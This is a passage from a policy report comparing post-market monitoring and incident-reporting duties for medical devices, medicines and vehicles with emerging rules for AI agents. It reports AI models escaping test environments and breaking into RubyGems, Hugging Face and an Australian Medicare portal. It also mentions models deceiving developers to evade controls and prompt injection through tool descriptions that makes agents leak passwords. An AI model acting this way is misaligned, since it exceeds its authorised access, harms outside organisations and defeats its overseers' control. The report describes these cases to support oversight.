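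| US medical devices, FDA-ordered surveillance | A manufacturer that receives an order | The order itself, possible for certain riskier devices such as long-term implants | Plan within 30 days; surveillance starts within 15 months | Whatever the approved plan sets out, for instance a registry or a new study |
| US vehicles, early-warning data | Vehicle and parts manufacturers, with fuller duties for large ones | Nothing specific; the reports are regular | Every quarter, within 60 days of its end | Totals of complaints, warranty claims and field reports the company has received, plus claims about deaths and injuries |
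| US vehicles, defect notices | Manufacturer | The manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists or that a vehicle breaches a standard | 5 working days | None |
| US standing order on crashes (2025 version) | Named manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | A crash with the system in use up to 30 seconds before, if it involved for example a death, hospital treatment or an airbag; also lesser crashes of automated vehicles | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | None, though many of these vehicles transmit crash data themselves |
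| EU consumer products | Mainly the manufacturer | The product is dangerous, or has caused an accident with death or serious harm to health | Immediately for dangerous products; without undue delay for accidents | The manufacturer must offer a complaints channel, investigate complaints and keep a register |
| US consumer products | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information suggesting a defect that could be a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after an investigation that should normally take no more than 10 working days | No general duty to search |

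Except under EU device law and individual FDA orders, companies mostly have to deal properly with the information that reaches them.

The five days for a vehicle defect notice start when the manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that there is a defect, so a company that is slow to reach a conclusion is also slow to report. Congress added the early-warning data in 2000, after a series of fatal rollovers of Ford Explorers with Firestone tyres, so that the regulator could see complaints and claims before the manufacturer reached a conclusion. The standing order goes further for automated vehicles by requiring the company to report a crash whether or not anyone thinks the software was at fault. Defect notices still apply to these vehicles, as in Waymo's recalls of its driverless cars.

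### Waiting for complaints and searching for signals

Medicines regulators use both passive and active monitoring. Monitoring is passive when the manufacturer or regulator waits for someone to report a problem, and active when it examines data on users whether or not anyone has complained.

The passive part starts when a doctor or patient suspects that a medicine caused a reaction and reports it. Regulators collect these reports in large databases and look for combinations of medicine and reaction that turn up unusually often. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio,

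$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)},$$

where $a$ is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction, $b$ the number that link it to other reactions, and $c$ and $d$ the same two numbers for all other medicines. If 30 of 600 reports on a new drug mention liver damage, against 1% of reports on other drugs, the ratio is 5 and somebody should investigate. It doesn't mean that the drug makes liver damage five times as likely. The database contains reports, not patients, so nobody can tell from it how many people took the drug without any trouble.

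The FDA built Sentinel to get that denominator, and launched it in full in 2016 after a pilot. Health insurers and hospital groups keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends them all the same program, which they run on their own data, returning totals instead of individual records. The network covers more than 100 million people. Before the FDA can order a company to run a new safety study of a medicine, it has to consider whether Sentinel could answer the question.

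The two methods gave very different results for the blood thinner dabigatran. After the FDA approved the drug in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of the older drug warfarin. Bleeding in the gut led to hospital treatment 1.6 times per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 times on warfarin. The FDA attributed the many reports to doctors reporting problems with a new drug more readily than the familiar problems of an old one.

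Active data can also mislead, as that comparison did by not adjusting for differences between the two groups of patients. Graham and colleagues (2015) adjusted for these differences in a study of more than 134,000 elderly Medicare patients. They found that dabigatran carried a 28% higher risk of major gut bleeding than warfarin, but a much lower risk of bleeding in the brain. The many reports had therefore exaggerated the problem, while the first active check had understated it.

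Sentinel has also been less useful for devices. American insurance claims generally record that a patient received an artificial hip but not which model, so searching them can't separate a bad implant from a good one. An agent's logs would have the same defect if they recorded its actions but not its configuration at the time.

Medicines law in Europe is itself changing. In December 2026 the European Medicines Agency, EMA (2026), welcomed the publication of new EU pharmaceutical legislation.

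### How well the duties work

The best-known figure on under-reporting dates from 1986, when the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious a problem was, the less likely it was to be reported. At that time only manufacturers and importers had to report, and they could not report problems that hospitals had not told them about. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

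No newer study seems to have repeated the audit for devices in general. For medicines, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions reported with the number that occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85%. This is probably partly because doctors in many countries report voluntarily.

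*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within the legal limit of 30 days and took more than six months to send 9%. Most of the rest lacked usable dates. The data include only reports that the FDA received, so they can't show how many reports manufacturers never sent.

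Even when manufacturers file reports, outsiders may struggle to find them. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers file summaries, covering at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016, in a database that the public could not see. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data. The EU's device rules also allow periodic summaries of similar, well-understood incidents if the authorities agree. These summaries could also hide incidents from the public if outsiders could not see how many each one covers.

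Companies also delay acting on dangers they know about. Staff at General Motors had known about faulty ignition switches for years before the company recalled about 2.6 million cars for them in 2014, and a compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths to the fault. The regulator missed the fault too. According to the transport department's inspector general, General Motors sent the regulator a police report in 2007 that named the switch as a possible reason why an airbag had not opened, but the two officials who read the report overlooked this. The exercise company Peloton had more than 150 reports of people, pets and objects being pulled under one of its treadmill models, including the death of a child, by the time it informed the CPSC. Peloton paid a penalty of about $19 million in 2023.

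These duties can still be useful. The hip registry exposed a bad implant, and reports of harm have led to many recalls. But a reporting duty works best when someone notices the harm, connects it to the product and has little to lose by reporting it. The reports are also a weak measure of how often harm occurs.

### AI-based medical devices

In the EU, software that helps diagnose or treat patients is subject to the same monitoring duties as an infusion pump. The Medical Devices Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, so a gradual loss of accuracy can qualify even if nothing has broken. Great Britain has its own rules. According to the UK government's guidance *Medical devices*, stronger monitoring requirements for devices in general, including those that use AI, came into force on 16 June 2025.

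The United States relies more on recommendations. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advised makers of AI devices on how to plan for monitoring performance in use, and in September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure that performance in hospitals. Neither document is binding. Since February 2026, US device manufacturers in general have had to follow the international quality standard ISO 13485, which requires a process for collecting feedback after production but does not specify how to check whether a model has become less accurate.

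Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that during 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. He explains that a model that did well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients and data, and the decline can go unnoticed for months. He adds that the new duties will help only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

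*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against the records of one American university hospital. The program had missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that its developer had reported. This was a difference between places, not necessarily a change over time, but passive monitoring would struggle to detect either, because a doctor who gets no alert doesn't know there is anything to report. Similarly, a candidate whom the recruitment agent wrongly rejects can't tell that it would have suggested an interview a month earlier.

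*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines reports on about 950 AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, though the others are very unlikely to have worked perfectly. The paper concludes that the database, which developed around reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, is not sufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A model that performs slightly worse for one group of patients produces no single event to report. Detecting the problem requires comparing the model's outputs with what later happened to the patients.

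### The proposed revision of the EU's device rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, which it considers too costly for manufacturers, especially small ones. It estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the monitoring duties as follows.

| Duty | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
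|---|---|---|
| Periodic report, classes IIb and III | Update at least every year | Update in the first year after certification, then every two years, or when the balance of benefit and risk changes significantly |
| Periodic report, class IIa | Update when necessary, and at least every two years | Update when necessary |
| Serious incidents with the 15-day limit | 15 days | 30 days |
| Rise in minor events | Report it if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks | Report it if it could significantly affect that balance |
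| Preventive and corrective action | The manufacturer informs the authorities | The authorities may ask the manufacturer to inform them |

The 2-day and 10-day limits would stay, and manufacturers would still have to report recalls and other corrective actions in the field. Most of the changes would reduce the flow of information to authorities. The rule on minor events is an exception, because it would require manufacturers to report some increases in these events before they could show that the resulting risk was unacceptable. For a product that gradually gets worse without a dramatic incident, that rule may matter more than the longer deadlines.

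Makers of AI devices would feel two further changes. The Commission would put some software in a lower risk class, and software that fell from class IIa to class I would no longer need a periodic safety report of the fuller kind. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of that law's requirements, including its own monitoring duties, do not apply directly. (Another part of the proposal deals with changes that a manufacturer and its notified body agree on in advance.)

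*Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June 2026 progress report from the Council of the European Union, records general support among member states for the changes to monitoring and incident reporting. Several governments were wary of the cumulative effect, because checks before sale would become lighter while reports after sale became rarer, and they asked for a careful balance between the two.

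On 8 December 2026 the ministers reached a political agreement on a compromise drafted by the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, welcomed some progress in a press release the same day, *Medizinprodukte*, but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is not neutral, but several governments had raised the same concern about cumulative effects in June.

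The European Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common version, and manufacturers must meet the existing deadlines until the new law takes effect.

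## Which monitoring duties apply to AI agents now?

Hardly any law today requires providers to monitor their AI agents the way manufacturers of infusion pumps must monitor their pumps. The EU's AI Act contains similar duties, but only for high-risk systems, and they take effect on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable models already have some duties, and laws on security, privacy and consumer protection cover a few kinds of failure.

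### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 72 of the AI Act puts the main duty on the provider of a high-risk system, who must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The EU's device rules also use the phrase "actively and systematically". The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's main requirements, which include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For the recruitment agent, useful data would include how often recruiters overrule its suggestions and whether it rejects applicants from some groups more often than others. The employer, as the deployer, holds most of these data, but Article 72 mentions only data that deployers "may" provide.

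Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. An ordinary email service is not an AI system, so a narrow reading would leave out the email tool that the employer connects on day 30. Recital 155, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, refers more broadly to "other devices and software". Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Even on the narrow reading, a provider that ignored the email tool could hardly judge whether the agent was still accurate and under human oversight.

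Deployers have a lighter duty under Article 26. The employer must monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think the agent poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. This monitoring depends on instructions the provider writes, so if they date from day 0 and don't mention email or memory, the employer has little guidance on what to watch after day 60.

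Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A widespread infringement is roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in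 several member states. As with medical devices, the first report can be incomplete, and the provider must inform the authority before making changes that could obscure the causes. The article doesn't address an agent that overwrites its own memory in the meantime, so a careful provider would copy the memory first.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider "immediately". The Commission interprets this as within 24 hours in its draft guidance on Article 73, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duties (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*). The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by August 2025 but had not published a final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

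These duties are weaker than those for medical devices. Device manufacturers must report near misses, while the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that lead to harm. The Act does not require providers to report a statistically significant rise in minor events or to submit periodic safety reports. An independent body would not normally review the recruitment agent's monitoring plan either, since providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

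This matters because the agent's most likely serious harm is discrimination. Suppose that from day 60 its memory leads it to recommend rejection more often for people with career breaks, most of whom are women. No single case would reveal the problem, as with AI medical devices that work less well for one group. Unless someone compares rejection rates, no one will become aware of an incident and the 15 days will never start. If the agent instead became stricter with every applicant, there would probably be nothing to report, even if it turned away many good candidates.

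The report normally goes to the national authority in the country where the incident occurred. But under the amended Act, with some exceptions, it goes to the AI Office, part of the Commission, if the same company or group built both the agent and its general-purpose model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform, probably including LinkedIn's hiring agent. The recruitment agent in the example runs on another firm's model, so its provider would report to a national authority.

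### The monitoring template and the starting dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in July 2026. Originally, the Commission had to set a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of what the plan had to contain, by 2 February 2026. The amended Article 72 instead asks the Commission for guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, and recital 41 of the new regulation describes the template as voluntary. The plan itself is still compulsory. Some online copies of Article 72, such as the one on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, still show the old wording.

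Providers therefore have more freedom to fit the plan to their product. They can also decide whether it covers new tools, memory and permissions. The guidance arrives only three months before the first duties take effect.

The starting date for AI systems in products, such as medical devices or lifts, is harder to work out. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a legal tracker, states that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to providers of such systems since 2 August 2026. The text gives this reading some support, because the amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The monitoring and reporting duties are in Chapter IX, where the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. The original Act had delayed the classification of product-related systems, along with "the corresponding obligations", until August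 2027. The amendment, which was meant to give companies more time, replaced that sentence and dropped the reference to corresponding obligations. On the tracker's reading, this brought the monitoring duties for these systems forward by a year.

The rest of the amended Act points strongly to 2 August 2028 instead:

1. Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1.
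2. Monitoring has to show whether a system still meets the requirements in Section 2, which is also postponed.
3. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies to them, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, so it includes Articles 72 and 73.
4. Recital 42 requires equivalent monitoring rules for AI in machinery by 2 August 2028, to match the date when the high-risk rules take effect.

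The third point is the strongest, because any product on sale today went on sale before August 2028, so the exemption covers it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this reading. It lists general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy as areas enforced since August 2026, and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products. The tracker is probably wrong, though no court seems to have ruled on the question.

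The same reasoning gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent. But if its provider puts it on the market in 2026 and then makes no significant changes to its design, Article 111(2) will exempt it after that date too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the old cut-off for this exemption, 2 August 2026. The exemption will depend largely on whether features the provider adds later, such as memory, count as significant changes to the design.

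### Which agents fall outside

Whether an AI system is high-risk under the Act depends on the use its provider intends, not on how capable or autonomous it is. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including analysing job applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruitment agent is high-risk from day 0, even though it only makes suggestions at first. Its provider could not rely on the exception for systems that prepare a human decision, because that exception excludes systems that profile people, and assessing a candidate from a CV is almost certainly profiling.

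| What the agent does | Status under the AI Act | Duty to monitor it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | High-risk use | Articles 26, 72 and 73, from 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses the creditworthiness of a bank's private customers | High-risk use | The same, but the bank can build the monitoring into systems it already has under financial law |
| Helps diagnose patients, as part of a medical device that needs a notified body | High-risk product | Device law now; the AI Act from 2 August 2028, unless the proposed revision of the device rules changes this first |
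| Performs a safety function in an industrial machine | Mainly under machinery law since the 2026 amendment | Rules that the Commission must write, applicable by 2 August 2028 |
| Answers customers' questions | Transparency rules only | None under the Act; the customer must be able to tell that it is an AI |
| Writes and runs code | Usually no specific duties | None under the Act |

While preparing its original proposal in 2021, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no duties at all, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies did not yet use agents widely, so the estimate is weak evidence about agents in particular. But many of the agents in the experiments and incidents above wrote code, dealt with customers or ran a shop, and a provider could sell similar agents without a monitoring plan.

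A general office agent is a harder case. Its provider may never have intended it for recruitment, but an employer can still ask it to rank 200 CVs. The employer may then take on the provider's duties because it has changed the agent's purpose, perhaps without realising it.

### Duties on the developer of the underlying model

The company that makes the underlying model can have monitoring duties even if the agent isn't high-risk. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice usually the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

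A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out one way to comply. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, offering channels for reporting problems, running bug bounties and watching public forums for misuse. They also give independent evaluators access to their models.

The code comes closer than Article 72 to addressing changes in configuration. Signatories must update their safety report on a model if something seriously undermines its conclusions, and the code's examples include giving the model additional tools and a material change in how AI systems use it. It also sets deadlines for an initial incident report:

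| Incident | Initial report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After that, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the problem is solved, and a final report within 60 days of the solution.

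The code would do little to help a rejected job applicant because it mainly covers dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The model's developer may also never learn that an employer has connected an email tool to an agent that another company built.

The Commission has begun enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information, which cover security, independent testing and post-market monitoring (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The duty to report incidents is still uncertain. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, but notes that the Act is not entirely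 clear on how severe an incident must be to require one.

### Are agents that escape from testing exempt?

There were other cases besides RubyGems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed the first of the break-ins described earlier. The AI Office found these voluntary disclosures insufficient and requested information about the incidents from both companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

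By December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies could cite Article 2(8) in their defence, which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment when something enters the market, and that there is no clear consensus on whether the AI Office's powers reach models still in testing. A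 practical argument for the exemption is that companies run these tests to find dangerous behaviour before release, and might test or disclose less if every failure could lead to a fine.

The Commission takes a wider view and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Another part of the Act supports this view by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen well before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued that the break-ins could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the legal powers exist but thinks the AI Office needs more resources and political backing.

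Article 2(8) also contains an exception that keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An exercise that reaches the internet because of a misconfiguration doesn't fit that definition well, even though the models attacked real organisations.

The exemption looks strongest for a model that its developer never releases. It looks weakest for a model that was already on sale at the time of the test, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore have to establish which models took part in each incident and whether they were on the EU market at the time. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not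 be.

### Security, consumer and privacy law in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From December 2027, manufacturers must also find and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

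This law covers some agents that the AI Act does not. A commercial coding agent that programmers install on their own computers is probably covered. If attackers were hiding instructions in a tool's description to make the agent leak passwords, the agent's manufacturer might have to report this within a day. An agent that runs entirely as an online service is usually outside the law, unless it provides a function that a covered product needs. The recruitment agent would therefore probably fall outside the law if recruiters used it through a web browser.

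The Cyber Resilience Act is about security, so it covers an agent gradually becoming less fair or less careful only if an attacker or a security flaw is involved. For high-risk AI, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting those of the AI Act, but it does not replace human oversight or monitoring for accuracy.

It is unclear whether the General Product Safety Regulation, the source of the EU's consumer-product duties described earlier, covers AI agents. It defines a product as an "item" without specifying whether software on its own counts. One argument that it does is that the regulation requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". Another is that a recital of the AI Act describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems that aren't high-risk, although the recital refers to systems "related to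 products", which may mean only software in physical goods.

On the other hand, the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly lists software as a product. Lawmakers could have done the same in the safety regulation but did not. The regulation's reference to learning functions also makes sense if it means software inside a toy or an appliance.

The answer would matter most for personal agents that consumers use to shop, plan and send messages. Even a broad reading would leave large gaps, because the regulation protects only health and safety. It could cover an agent that gave dangerous advice about medicines, but not one that spent a user's savings on the wrong flights. The recruitment agent is a business tool, so the regulation would not cover it on either reading.

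Data protection law already applies to the recruitment agent. If the agent emails one candidate's documents to another on day 31, the employer generally has 72 hours from discovering this to notify the data protection authority, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect people, so the employer would need a legal basis for removing human approval on day 90. Neither rule requires the employer to check whether the agent has started judging CVs differently.

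### The United States

No general US federal law requires companies to monitor AI agents after release, but some states require developers of the largest models to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. EU law is unclear about such internal use.

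California sets a high threshold for these incidents. They include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law covers an agent that wrongly rejects job applicants.

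New York City already requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' selection rates by sex and ethnicity every year. This is closer to monitoring behaviour than anything in the state laws, but an agent can change a lot in a year. An audit done just before day 0 could remain valid throughout the 90 days, even though the agent gained email, memory and permission to reject applicants after the audit.

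The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has general authority to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including material on safety incidents and safeguards. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that it later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can sometimes make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a company that advertised careful monitoring and did not carry it out could be deceiving its customers. The inquiries themselves don't create a duty to monitor.

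In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. The proposals differ in how much more they would require once a model is in use.

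| Proposal | Main feature | What it would mean after release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator could act against a dangerous model, but the developer would have no federal safety standard to keep meeting |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Despite the name, its most distinctive check comes before release |
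| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could follow problems as they arise, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give developers the strongest reason to keep monitoring their models, because they would pay for harm they failed to notice. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three focus on developers of frontier models, so an employer that connects a new tool to an agent would probably see little change.

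### Would any of these rules have caught the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The table shows whether existing rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

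| Rule | Who must report | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | No. The duty had not started, and reports go to authorities in the EU country where an incident occurs |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Possibly, if the breach was serious enough and the research exemption did not apply, but the report would have gone to the AI Office |
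| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Probably not, because the known effects were far below the threshold, and the report would have gone to California |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | No. It had not taken effect |
| Australia's data breach rules | The organisation that holds the personal data | Not to OpenAI as the intruder. The duty falls on the organisation whose data are exposed, and only if serious harm is likely |

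None of them would clearly have done so. Australia's data breach rules rely on an organisation noticing when somebody has broken into its systems. In this case, the company behind the intruding agent was better placed to know, but the rules did not require it to disclose the intrusion. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents.

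Even a stricter version of the AI Act's incident rules would not fully solve this, because the rules depend on how severe the harm is, and a developer may not know that in the first few days. The American standing order on vehicle crashes is a better model because the crash itself triggers the report. A similar rule could require developers to notify the owner of any outside system that their agent had entered without permission.

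## When does a change to an agent count as a new product in law?

If someone substantially changes a high-risk system after it goes on the market, the AI Act treats the result as a new AI system that needs a new conformity assessment. An employer that makes such a change to recruitment software it bought becomes the provider, and needs its own technical documentation, quality management system and monitoring plan.

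The recruitment agent's new assessment would be much less demanding than one for an infusion pump, because under the European Commission's *Article 43* the agent's provider carries it out itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, lets companies skip tests of anything the change did not affect. But self-assessment also means that the company deciding whether a change requires a new assessment is the one that would have to carry it out.

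Like the other high-risk rules, these will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, so the example below assumes that the agent goes on sale after that date.

### What makes a modification substantial

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions. First, the provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in its initial conformity assessment. Second, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the main high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A change that the provider properly foresaw is therefore never a substantial modification, even if it greatly alters what the agent does.

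The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers the type of task and the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider's instructions require a recruiter to send every message, an agent that starts sending messages itself may have a new intended purpose even though it still does recruitment.

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably substantial if nobody assessed them at the start. He finds it harder to classify smaller changes, such as using the system for every job the company advertises, retraining it on the latest year of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's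 own settings.

The wording on compliance is also unclear, because it sets no minimum size for the effect and doesn't require the system to get worse. Read literally, it could cover a new approval step that makes the agent safer. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is wider still, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A cautious authority could rely on that wording.

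Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the definition, so that companies don't delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the supporters of the series that published his paper, and a narrow reading would suit them. His concern is still reasonable, because an agent may change every week. In June 2026 the Commission was preparing guidelines on which changes the definition covers.

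Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Lawyers could disagree about whether an agent with a memory "learns" when its weights stay fixed. The recital's description of learning, "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", fits memory well. The answer may matter little in practice, since a planned change falls outside Article 3(23) anyway.

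### Who becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- it makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

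The original company then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but it remains the provider of the unmodified copies it has sold to other customers.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act specifies what the original company must still give the new provider. Where relevant, this includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The amendment also made breaches of this duty subject to possible fines. Without such help, an employer could hardly assess an agent that another company had built.

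The original company is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a general office assistant can do this in its terms of use. The exception doesn't seem to cover the maker of a recruitment agent, because its product is high-risk from the start.

The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools about the information and assistance they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt. If connecting an email service made the employer the provider, the employer would need such an agreement with the email company. A large email company has little reason to negotiate one with a single customer.

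The employer may not notice that it has become the provider. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the employer and the software company could both go on believing that the software company is responsible for the agent.

### The Blue Guide test and gradual change

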